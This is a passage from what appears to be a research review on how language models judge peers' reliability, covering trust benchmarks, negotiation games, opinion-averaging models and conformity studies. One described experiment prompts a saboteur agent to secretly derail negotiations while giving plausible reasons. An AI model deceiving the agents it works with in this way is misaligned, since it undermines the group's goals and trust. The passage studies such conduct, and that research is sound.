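The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting. An empty or unreadable reply counts as an error and ends the scenario, which prevents at most two later decisions. DeepSeek missed 82 later decisions this way and Qwen missed 98, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors and 49 of Qwen's 158 were empty or unreadable replies. DeepSeek's readable answers were right at least 95% of the time.

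The testing columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model can test one of two partners before work begins, knowing that one of them may later be replaced. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and a waste of money in 32. Claude Sonnet 5 skipped the test in only five scenarios, three of them among the 32 where skipping was right. Its high score on useful tests is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that always bought the right test would score even higher on them. DeepSeek was much more selective, skipping 22 of the 32 needless tests and only two of the 42 useful ones.

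The models bought 108 needless tests, 107 of them on the partner who was certain to stay, whose result would remain relevant. They seem to have recognized which test would be more informative but missed that it wasn't worth the price. In 61 of these cases, the test would have been worthless even if it had been free.

The benchmark's prompt tells the model to use only the stated rules and to minimize expected cost, so making extra checks in case the numbers are wrong is an error. Extra checks would be easier to defend outside the benchmark, where a developer's estimate of a partner's reliability may be wrong.

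### Learning from ordinary work

A model can also learn about a partner by giving it work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action costs slightly more immediately but produces feedback that saves money later. For example, a model can use one adviser's route for an expected immediate cost of 1.860 or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. Using one route shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. Over all three decisions, using one adviser costs 8.681 and reserving both costs 9.282.

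Sonnet chose the better long-term action in one of the 15 scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Every wrong first choice was the action with the lowest immediate cost. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes similar behavior in older models, which could work out which option to try next but then chose the best option they had already tried.

Seven of the 15 blueprints also have a version in which the model can buy the same kind of information as an explicit audit. Sonnet made the best first choice in none of the seven ordinary versions but in all seven audit versions. Qwen did so in one ordinary version and all seven audit versions. Chu and Huang conclude that learning through work is a separate skill from being willing to verify. But all seven audits were worth buying, and Sonnet bought nearly every test it was offered elsewhere, so its perfect score may reflect a habit of buying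 checks rather than an understanding of their value.

Decisions about whom to help require the same kind of planning. In one assembly task, a model can spend 0.6 to improve either of two partners. Help would raise the timing partner's chance of success from 69% to 85% and the compatibility partner's from 55% to 78%. Sonnet helped the compatibility partner, which has more to gain, but helping the timing partner gives a lower total expected cost (12.39 versus 14.31).

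Sonnet's choice would be right if success only required both partners to succeed independently. Helping with compatibility would then give a 53% chance of success, compared with 47% for helping with timing. The best choice is different here because of how much is lost from each kind of failure and how the model can work around it in the later jobs. The regret of 1.93 is more than seven times that of the needless archive test, though the accuracy figures count each as one error.

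### The right reaction but the wrong action

To test how models react to a partner's record, Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed only in the feedback, and showed each history in a separate conversation. The difference should change the model's next action in 31 pairs but not in the other five, such as when the three-job example is about to end and only the result of the Y job differs.

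Each pair gets two scores. The first measures whether the model changed or kept its action as it should, and the second also requires both actions to be the best available.

| Model | Changed or kept its action correctly | Both actions were best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 30 |
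| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 32 | 29 |

A choice of contracts shows how the two scores can differ. A partner has done one job under a default contract. The best choice is to keep that contract if the job passed its quality check and to switch to a performance contract if it failed. The performance contract costs more but can lead the partner to work harder. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a still more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases. All the models except Sol changed their choice when they should have but missed the best choice in at least one case.

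If the experimenters had looked only at whether the record affected the model's choice, they would have counted this as a success. Most of the tests discussed so far can show only that kind of effect, because they have no calculated best action to compare with the model's choice.

A model could also get a high first score just by changing its action every time the history changed. It would be right on 31 of the 36 pairs, almost as many as Qwen. The action should stay the same in only five pairs, so the test is a weak measure of whether models overreact to irrelevant evidence.

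### Do exact probabilities help?

A wrong decision can come from a wrong belief about the partner or from a bad choice given that belief. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits regret into these two parts by asking a model for both a probability and an action. Belief loss is the regret of the action that the stated probability implies, and the optimization residual is the remaining regret.

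Suppose the partner in the three-job example succeeded at the first job and the model uses the backup for the last job, a choice with a regret of 0.32. If the model had said the partner's chance of success was 65%, the backup would be the best choice given that belief, and the whole 0.32 would be belief loss. If it had correctly said 73.5%, the whole 0.32 would be optimization residual.

Chu and Huang tried to remove the first kind of error in 24 scenarios by giving the models the exact probability of each of the partner's hidden states, updated after every piece of feedback. They did not tell the models which action to take or what they would lose in the long run by taking it. This table compares decisions that followed the same history and had readable answers both times.

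| Model | Scenarios fully correct, without probabilities | With probabilities | Decisions improved | Decisions worsened | Decisions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 20 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 46 |
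| Qwen3.8 27B | 12 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 39 |

Across all seven models, 18 of 396 decisions improved and ten got worse. Chu and Huang attribute these changes to the probabilities. But each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, and its answers may vary from run to run. Without a second run in the original condition, we can't tell how many of the 28 changes the probabilities caused. Qwen's large gain, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, seems to come mostly from giving more readable answers, since only two of its 39 comparable decisions improved.

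Giving the model the probabilities made a much larger difference in an experiment from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026). One of three boxes contains a prize, and the model can either commit to a box or check one first. Checking multiplies any later reward by a known factor. The best strategy is to commit once a box's probability exceeds that factor and otherwise to check the likeliest box. Qwen3-8B followed this strategy in 23% of trials without the probabilities and in 94% with them.

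The two results are compatible. Without the probabilities, Qwen3-8B lacked information that the best strategy requires, whereas Chu and Huang's models could always calculate them from the prompt. Knowing the probabilities also helps less in a three-step task, where the model still has to compare the long-term consequences of its actions.

Models also make better decisions when they reason before acting. With its thinking mode turned off, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, even when it had the probabilities. Sun and colleagues found a smaller effect in a newer model, GPT-5.5. When they gave it a probability and asked for a single decision, it chose the action that the probability implied 100% of the time with medium thinking and 87.7% without thinking.

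### Longer tasks with vaguer rules

Near-perfect scores on these scenarios don't show that a model would judge equally well when to rely on a real partner. The prompt gives the model everything it needs to calculate the partner's reliability, and the partners only succeed or fail. They never argue for an answer or ask to be trusted. Three decisions are also too few for a partner to build a long track record or gradually get worse.

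A longer test with vaguer rules was much harder. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, came and went. The models saw noisy signs of these problems and had to explain each order in writing. A skill score of 0 matches a simple rule that ignores the signs, and a score of 1 matches a strategy that calculates the probability of each problem from them.

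Each of the four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week the problem began. But their average skill scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that detected no problems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap in strategic games, where models failed to turn accurate beliefs into the best actions.

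Deb and Krishnan attribute the lost skill to poor action rather than poor perception. This may be overstated, because the reference strategy uses the exact probabilities that each problem will start and persist, while the models had only a description in words. A model can correctly identify a canal closure and still misjudge how long it will last. DeepSeek responded to a two-week closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks and ordering far more stock than it needed.

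Claude Sonnet 5 overpaid for protection here as well, at least in its worst runs. It did worse than the simple rule in nine of the 49 scorable runs, and in each of those nine it spent more on air freight than the total amount by which it trailed the rule. It placed about nine in ten of those air orders in response to a real disruption. GPT-5.4 bought too little protection. In 63% of the runs with defective goods, it never ordered an inspection, even though it had named the problem in its explanations.

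## What happens when the agents really converse?

In live negotiations, language models can usually identify a participant who is sabotaging the group, but they often fail to act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), models scored one another's trustworthiness over a series of games. Instructions on how to use these scores raised one model's rate of agreement from 35.5% to 66.0%, even though the scores stayed the same. Other studies of interacting models describe how opinions spread through a group but rarely check whether the most influential agents deserved their influence.

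### What conversation adds and removes

In a quiz with scripted peers, such as KAIROS, the subject model can only accept or reject an answer. In a conversation, it can also ask for a peer's reasons, point out a mistake or contribute a fact that the others lack. Conversation matters most when no agent has all the evidence. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a hidden-profile task with groups of people, in which the members have to combine information distributed among them to reach the correct decision. A quiz that shows every agent the same question can't test whether agents combine information in this way.

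When the agents really converse, the experimenter gives up control over the peers. Suppose a peer is right in four of the first five rounds, but only because the subject model corrected it twice. The peer's record then partly reflects the subject model's ability, so the experimenter can't use that record as an independent measure of how trustworthy the peer is.

The cause of each revision is also less clear. If the subject model changes its answer after three peers have spoken, it may have responded to an argument, to the number of peers who agreed, or to a doubt it had raised itself. Researchers can regain some control by saving part of a live interaction and replaying it with a single change, as Sarker and colleagues did with their trust scores.

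### Negotiating with a saboteur

In their game, five agents represent a company and other groups with an interest in its project. They must settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each agent has a private score for every deal and a private minimum score it should accept. In each round, one agent proposes a deal, the other four vote on it, and all five give their reasons publicly. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without one.

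One agent, the saboteur, secretly tries to make the negotiation fail. It can give plausible reasons for rejecting a deal, so the honest agents can't easily tell it apart from a tough negotiator. Some honest agents are themselves prompted to hold out for more than their minimum. Every game has at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept, and they can pass any of them without the saboteur's vote.

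The same five agents play 20 games with different terms. They don't see the transcripts of earlier games, so the only thing an agent carries forward is a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. After each game, it reviews the transcript and gives every other agent a signal between 0 and 1 for how trustworthy its behavior was. It then updates each score with a moving average:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × signal

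All scores start at 0.5. If an agent gets a signal of 0.2 for obstructing the first game, its score falls to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. With the same signal every time, it falls to 0.35 after the second game and 0.25 after the fifth.

This average gives a new game the same weight after 20 games as after one, unlike an estimate based on the beta distribution. A single game with a signal of 0 always lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.63. Under a uniform prior, one failure after 20 successes lowers a beta estimate only from 0.95 to 0.91. The moving average therefore responds quickly when a partner changes, but it overreacts when a reliable partner has one bad game.

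Sarker and colleagues tried three scoring methods for producing the signal. The first used a fixed rubric, and the second used criteria that the model chose for itself. In the third, the model counted each agent's good and bad actions, and a program turned the counts into a beta estimate that gave older games less weight.

The experiments focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which newer models have since replaced. By the fifth game in the main set, 82.5% to 100% of assessments gave the saboteur a lower score than every honest agent, compared with 25% by chance. Gemini did best with its own criteria, and Grok did best with the rubric. The beta method was second best for both and was the only one with an average detection rate above 89% in every condition.

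### Good scores, few agreements

Agents that saw these scores without instructions on how to use them did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between a model's actual agreement rate and the highest rate it could reach with the same scores and the best possible instructions.

Nobody can try every possible instruction, but any instruction that helps shows that the gap is at least that large. The researchers therefore saved the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions, then gave them to Grok agents that did have instructions on using trust in proposals and votes. These are the agreement rates in games with one tough negotiator and three more flexible honest agents:

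| How the agents formed their scores | Scores only | Same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta estimate | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The gap was therefore at least 16.5 to 30.5 points. Better knowledge of who the saboteur was can't explain these gains, because the scores were identical.

Unexplained scores may have caused part of the gap by making agreement less likely. Grok agents with no trust scores reached agreement in 45.5% of games, ten percentage points more than agents with beta scores and no instructions. The instructions may also have helped regardless of the scores, since agents with the same instructions and random scores agreed in 55.5% of games. With real scores, the rate was 6 to 10.5 points higher than that.

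The result was also much weaker elsewhere. In games with two tough negotiators, the instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. They made little difference to Gemini in those games, even though Gemini formed the most accurate trust scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, when allowed to reason, agreed in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left almost no difference to detect.

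In the failed games, an honest agent had often proposed a deal that all four honest agents could accept, but one tough negotiator rejected it along with the saboteur. In games with two tough negotiators, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. If one agent will always vote no, the other four must all vote yes, so the tough negotiator's vote was decisive. The tough negotiator had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognized in its reasoning (only 0.8% of cases) that its own vote was decisive.

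Agents used trust to judge proposals instead. When an offer was above a voter's minimum, the voter accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often if the voter trusted the proposer. But a voter already knows exactly what each deal is worth to it, whatever the proposer's record. Low trust could be a reason to expect a better offer from someone else, but trust is much more useful for predicting the saboteur's next vote.

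The tough negotiators were prompted to concede only after evidence that the others were unlikely to offer more, so an agent that kept rejecting good deals may have been following its role. Additional instructions about trust could have worked partly by weakening that role. The trust-agreement gap is consistent with both role-following and a failure to reason about votes.

### Guessing what peers privately think

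Votes make each agent's position clear in a negotiation, but in many discussions agents have to infer it from vaguer comments. *Phantom Consensus* uses scripted comments to test how well models do this.

The benchmark has 480 scenarios. In one, a bank is reviewing a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous wallets. The correct decision is to refer it for further review, but the comments hint at approval, for instance by noting that the client's paperwork is complete. Each agent then makes its own decision and estimates what the other agents privately believe.

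Sheshanarayana and colleagues compared these hints with three other kinds of information: neutral comments, a claim that most agents support the wrong decision, and the other agents' actual private decisions. The table shows accuracy in each condition for four of the nine models. The last column shows how often a model that had read the hints misjudged what most of the others had privately decided.

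| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Hints | Claimed majority | Private decisions shown | Misjudged the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 75.2% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 81.1% | 57.9% | 63.4% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 34.6% | 56.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 72.8% | 29.2% | 26.1% | 77.1% | 55.6% |

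For Gemini and Mistral, hints lowered accuracy slightly more than an explicit claim about the majority did. Llama was slightly less accurate with neutral comments than with hints, so its drop in accuracy may have little to do with what the comments implied.

The last column is meant to measure social reasoning, but it is seriously flawed because the agents whose private decisions serve as the correct answer did not write the comments. Those agents made their decisions before seeing any comments, so a model that correctly reads the comments as leaning toward approval will usually be marked wrong. This could explain why Gemini, the newest model, had the highest error rate even though it moved from the correct decision to the hinted one in only 11% of cases. Qwen had the lowest error rate but made that move in 42% of cases. A fairer test would have each agent write its own comments and ask the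 others to infer its decision from them.

Showing the agents one another's private decisions restored most models' accuracy. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agents had been misled about their peers, because the decisions are also evidence about the right answer. Still, the result supports their advice to record every agent's answer before discussion starts.

### Averaging opinions

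Much older models of how a group's opinions change go back to DeGroot's work in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' opinions. The weights represent trust and add up to 1.

Suppose an agent gives option A a probability of 0.90, and its two neighbors give it 0.60 and 0.30. If the agent averages the three with equal weights, it moves to 0.60. If it puts a weight of 0.6 on its own opinion, 0.3 on the first neighbor's and 0.1 on the second's, it moves only to 0.75 (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30). If every agent gives every other some weight and the weights stay fixed, repeated averaging brings the group to a consensus, whether or not it is right.

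Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, tested a version in which agents also receive new evidence. In each round, an agent first updates its belief on a private clue, using Bayes' rule. It then combines its belief with its neighbors' beliefs:

new belief in option k ∝ Π (agent j's belief in k)^(weight of j)

The product includes the agent and its neighbors, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With two options, this is the same as averaging the log odds. An agent with odds of 9 to 1 and an equally weighted neighbor with odds of 1 to 1 arrive at 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

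Averaging differs from the rule for independent peers. If two agents start from even odds and independent evidence takes each to 9 to 1, Bayes' rule combines their evidence into odds of 81 to 1, but averaging leaves them at 9 to 1. Averaging wastes evidence here, but in a network it stops agents from becoming more confident each time the same evidence comes back to them through a neighbor.

Firsova and colleagues ran networks of 12 and 23 agents, all using the model gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received one descriptive tag, such as "crime," updated its probabilities, and then revised them after seeing its neighbors' probabilities. The beliefs stayed close to the averaging model's predictions in both networks and converged on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*.

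The predictions assumed that each agent weighted all its neighbors equally, and no neighbor was deliberately unreliable. The experiment therefore suggests that the model roughly averages the probabilities it sees, but not that it learns whom to trust. An experimenter could test for such learning by giving one agent misleading tags in every round and telling the others the correct film after each game. If the model tracks reliability, the other agents should give that agent less and less weight over a series of games, moving away from the equal-weight predictions.

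### When some agents are specialists

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, varied what the agents know. In their simulation, CoevolveSim, 48 agents in a network judge whether a medical statement is correct, such as the true one that terbutaline is a treatment for asthma. In each of ten rounds, an agent sees its neighbors' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, but not their reasons.

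The agents use models with 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 family: one generalist and 14 specialists with further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics. Roles are separate from this training, so an agent can have a medical model and the label "mathematician." The researchers compared four kinds of population:

- generalists that all have the same role
- generalists with random roles
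- generalists and specialists with random roles
- generalists and specialists with roles that match their training

An early version of the study by Savcisens and colleagues had 1,280 simulation runs, and the current one has 2,560. Roles affected how individual agents revised their beliefs but hardly changed the overall level of consensus. Introducing specialists had a much larger effect, more than doubling the shift in consensus in the early version.

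Some of this difference may come from the starting point. Generalists with the same role receive identical prompts and begin in complete agreement, so their consensus can't rise. Different models are more likely to disagree at first, which leaves more room for change. Consensus here means only the share of agents that hold the most common view, and that view may be wrong.

In the mixed populations, some agents consistently had more influence than others. The influence measure compares how far an agent's neighbors later move in the same direction as that agent with how far randomly chosen agents do. It doesn't account for whether the agent was right, so it can't show whether medical specialists earned their influence on medical questions.

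The researchers also tried to reproduce the results with simple statistical models. Each agent's current belief and the distribution of beliefs in the whole population were enough to predict the level of consensus, even though agents saw only their neighbors. In mixed populations, adding an agent's role and underlying language model improved predictions of its final belief. An averaging model can therefore predict a group's consensus well while poorly describing who influences each agent.

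### Does the size of the group matter?

Results from a small group may not carry over to a large one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues with new pairs until the population settles on one word or the game reaches a time limit.

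To simulate very large populations, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible sequence of remembered encounters, then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. The model's preference for one word affected the outcome more in larger populations. When GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African," the probability that the population settled on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially 100% with 1,000.

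Interaction could also reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay," but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay." The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Neither word is correct in this game, and copying a partner is a sensible way to earn points, so we can't tell from the results whether larger groups weigh reliability badly. The results do show that a test with six peers may miss a tendency that becomes decisive with 100, and that agents can end up in agreement without an information cascade or a persuasive argument.

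When agents exchange arguments, the number of opponents is only one source of influence. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that an agent's final decision also depended strongly on its peers' relative intelligence and on the length and style of their arguments. Length and style are much weaker reasons to change an answer than the number or ability of peers. But a longer argument may contain more evidence, so a fair test would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

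### Tracking beliefs from round to round

Different ways of recording a belief can suggest different causes for the same revision. Suppose a different peer speaks in each round of a discussion, and we could observe exactly how likely the subject model considers option A:

| Round | Probability of A | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.90 | A |
| 1 | 0.70 | A |
| 2 | 0.55 | A |
| 3 | 0.45 | B |

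The probabilities show that the first peer had twice as much effect on the model as the third. If we record only stated answers, the third peer seems to be the one that changed the model's answer.

CoevolveSim estimates such probabilities by asking the agent to choose 1 for "correct," 2 for "incorrect" or 3 for "neither," then taking the probabilities the model assigns to 1 and 2 as its next token. The remaining probability counts as "neither," including the chance that the model would start its reply with something else. These probabilities are not calibrated, so a value of 0.70 doesn't mean that the model is right 70% of the time.

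Savcisens and colleagues also measure how directly a belief moves, by dividing its net change by its total movement. In the table, the probability only falls, so the result is 1. If it had gone from 0.90 to 0.60, back up to 0.80 and then down to 0.45, the net change would still be 0.45, but the total movement would be 0.85 and the result 0.53. The model's stated answers would not show that its belief had moved in both directions.

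Another approach is to record the turn at which a model changes its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six older models up to four prewritten messages arguing for a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. After each message, they asked the question again in a separate prompt, so that this check couldn't influence later turns of the conversation. They read the answer from the model's probabilities for the first word of its response. A separate check is useful because a model may reject an argument in its reply but give a different answer when asked the question directly.

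On general yes-or-no questions, the average turn on which a model changed its answer was 1.3 for Llama 3.2-3B and 4.8 for GPT-4o-mini. These averages are hard to interpret because an answer that never changed counts as turn 6. A model averages 3.5 if it changes half its answers on turn 3 and the rest on turn 4, but also if it changes half on turn 1 and never changes the others. Reporting the share of answers still unchanged after each turn would be clearer.

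Asking a model how confident it is can change how easily it is persuaded. When Huang and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer, the share of Qwen 2.5-7B's answers about hate speech that withstood persuasion fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, but Mistral 7B became 36 points more resistant on the general questions. Confidence tended to fall gradually before an answer changed, so it might provide an early warning. An experimenter would have to check that asking for it wasn't causing the change.

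When agents write freely, researchers can have another model label the stance of each message. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) does this for simulated online discussions with the labels "favor," "against" and "not inferrable." On real posts, the automatic labels matched the reference labels with a kappa above 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and with two equally common labels, a value of 0.6 means 80% agreement. At that level, if labeling errors were independent, an agent that never changed its stance would appear to have changed it between two messages 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

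*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) keeps a stance score in a separate program, which extracts arguments from the discussion, stores them, and updates the log-odds of a claim. One setting controls how strongly new evidence counts, and another how firmly the agent holds to its earlier view. For example, suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.70, or log-odds of 0.85. Under a simple rule of this kind, an opposing argument with a strength of 1 would lower the probability to 0.46 if it counted fully, but only to 0.59 if it counted half.

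As *Belief Engine* explains, researchers can then trace each change in stance to particular arguments and the weights they received. This record is much more informative than a transcript, but it describes the program's updates, not how the language model would have changed its mind without the program. In a test on human discussions, the method reconstructed people's views best when their final opinion followed the extracted evidence. It did less well when people kept their view or moved against the evidence, which is when researchers would most want to know what else influenced people's views.

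## Are the scores valid measures of social robustness?

Most of the published scores are not valid measures of social robustness on their own. A conformity rate measures how often a model changed its answer after reading its peers' answers, but the peers may not have caused the change. When Hu and Qu (July 2026) removed the peers from the prompt and left only the answer they had given, small models still abandoned two-thirds of their correct answers. This problem affects comparisons between peers with different records or labels less than it affects overall rates. But no published study appears to show that either kind of score predicts how a model behaves in a working multi-agent system.

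### The same answer without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu asked six open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, each twice. The model first saw only the question and its options, and the second time it also saw its first answer and a short block of inserted text. Both times, they took the most probable option as the model's answer, so random sampling couldn't make the two answers differ.

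In the main test, the inserted block had six lines that all gave the wrong answer the model had considered most plausible. In the version with no speaker, each line was just "The answer is B" (or another letter). Other versions attributed the answer to numbered people, to named peers who sounded fairly sure, or to a panel of expert professors.

Two baseline prompts contained no answer. One only asked the models to double-check, and they gave up 10.3% of their correct answers. The other added six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully, and they gave up 19.7%. The table shows the results when the six lines did contain an answer.

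| Source of the six lines | Correct answers given up, lines wrong | Correct answers given up, lines right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 66.5% | 25.7% | 40.8 |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% | 32.6 |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 16.2% | 50.6 |
| Panel of experts | 79.4% | 15.7% | 63.7 |

Compared with no speaker, the expert panel raised the rate of harmful revision by 12.9 points, named peers raised it by 0.3, and numbered people lowered it by 9.1. Hu and Qu use the rate with no speaker as a baseline and attribute only the increase above it to the source. By that measure, most of the revision scored as conformity in benchmarks isn't a social effect.

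But a floor shouldn't be higher than the total, and it is when the speakers are numbered people. A model may treat a bare "The answer is B" like an answer key, and the same words from "Person 1" as one person's opinion. If so, adding a speaker changes how the model interprets the text, and subtracting one rate from the other doesn't isolate the social effect.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Numbered people lowered the rate by 31 points for Qwen2.5-7B but raised it by 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Experts added 30 points for Llama but less than 4 for Qwen, which had already given up 91.8% of its correct answers with no speaker.

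### What the controls rule out

Rewording each of the six lines barely changed the result (65.9%), so the effect doesn't depend on identical wording. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the rate fell to 15.2%, between the two baselines. So the models were moving toward a particular answer, not just reacting to text that looked like an answer.

A third control, which hid the answer options, is less convincing than it first appears. Two of the models gave up 75.4% of their correct answers when a wrong answer appeared with no speaker, but they also gave up about 49% when the prompt only asked them to double-check, a difference of 26.5 points. Some of these changes may be scoring errors, because another language model decided whether two free-form answers meant the same thing. The expert panel added only 2.1 points in this setting.

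Hu and Qu also compared repeated lines with distinct speakers. One unattributed line overturned 91.6% of two models' correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. One named speaker overturned 51.3%, and six overturned 62.7%. A single unattributed line can have more influence than six apparent peers, which supports their warning against counting agreeing sources as independent votes. However, repeating the line made it less persuasive, so repetition can't explain the main result.

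In another experiment with the same two models and datasets, six identical lines overturned 97.0% of correct answers, 22 percentage points more than in this experiment. Some other detail of the prompts probably explains the gap, which is larger than the average effect of the expert panel.

### Answers lost without any disagreement

When all six lines gave the correct answer without naming a speaker, the models still abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers. Conformity can't explain this, since nothing in the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The rate is closer to the 19.7% for neutral reminders than to the 10.3% for double-checking, so much of the instability may come from reading any extra text before answering again. The repetition may also have led some models to treat the answer as suspect.

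Qu and colleagues saw similar instability when all six peers said only that they were unsure. Four small models changed 25.3% of their answers overall, with rates from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B. A benchmark that treats every change as influence would also attribute these changes to the peers.

Allowing for instability makes the source look more important than the 12.9-point figure suggests. The last column of the table gives the answers lost when the lines were wrong minus those lost when the lines were right, which isolates the effect of the answer they contained. By this measure, experts add 22.9 points to the effect of unattributed text, and named peers add 9.8. Compared with unattributed text, these speakers made models about as likely or more likely to adopt a wrong answer, and less likely to abandon a correct answer the speakers supported. Most of the effect still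 occurs when the text is unattributed.

### Is it a mistake to believe unattributed text?

A model may reasonably treat "The answer is B" as evidence, since people who put an answer in a prompt often have a reason. These models also had reason to use the added text, because they answered only about 46% of the questions correctly on their own. Their answers depended partly on how the prompt described the text's source. In the experiment where six unattributed lines overturned 97.0% of correct answers, the rate was 98.9% when the prompt called the text a retrieved reference and 52.0% when it called the text an unrelated random string.

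However, a random string gives a model no reason to abandon half of its correct answers. The models also did badly when the evidence was balanced. When they saw three lines giving the correct answer and three giving the wrong one, none attributed to a speaker, they abandoned 44.3% of their correct answers. A model that weighed the lines as evidence would have kept its first answer, because the two sides cancel out.

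Asking the models why they changed their answers doesn't settle the matter. After harmful revisions with no speaker, 95% of their explanations were about the content of the question, even though the experimenters hadn't changed it. Only 1.4% mentioned having reconsidered.

### Which results survive?

The peers in Hu and Qu's study had no interaction history, so the study doesn't test whether models use track records. Nor does it undermine earlier comparisons in which the same peers give the same answer in two conditions and only their record differs, because the effect of the answer alone is present in both conditions and largely cancels out. This applies to KAIROS's comparison of peers with high and low rapport and to the comparison between Blue and Green peers, but not to BenchForm's conformity rate under Wrong Guidance.

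This protection is weaker when the bare answer has a very large effect. If Qwen2.5-7B already gives up 91.8% of its correct answers with no peers, a good record could hardly make it more likely to follow its peers.

### Do current models behave this way?

Hu and Qu tested models from 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the no-speaker control on current frontier models.

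*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) is the closest study. It tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word, such as "The soup at the plain roadside café was surprisingly ___." Each model first filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it normally used. It then chose between words 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

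| Word that ten participants picked | Increase in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used | 49 points |
| A word it never used, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 points |
| A word it never used, with some shared meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never used, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

Even one participant raised the model's use of another of its usual words by 22 points. With ten, the increase ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

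The repeated trials make it unlikely that the shift is due to chance, but the test has no condition in which the word appears without a speaker, so some of the shift may come from reading the word several times. The results also don't show that frontier models give up correct answers. Several words can suit the same blank, so a model can often agree with the group without being wrong, and the models didn't follow the group when its word would have substantially changed the meaning.

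### Normative or informational influence?

Hu and Qu interpret most of the effect as informational, because models moved further when the text looked like evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tests for normative influence, using a question with no correct answer. A group of 20 must vote on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. The prompt gives the model a private preference for one fruit and states that other members prefer the alternative.

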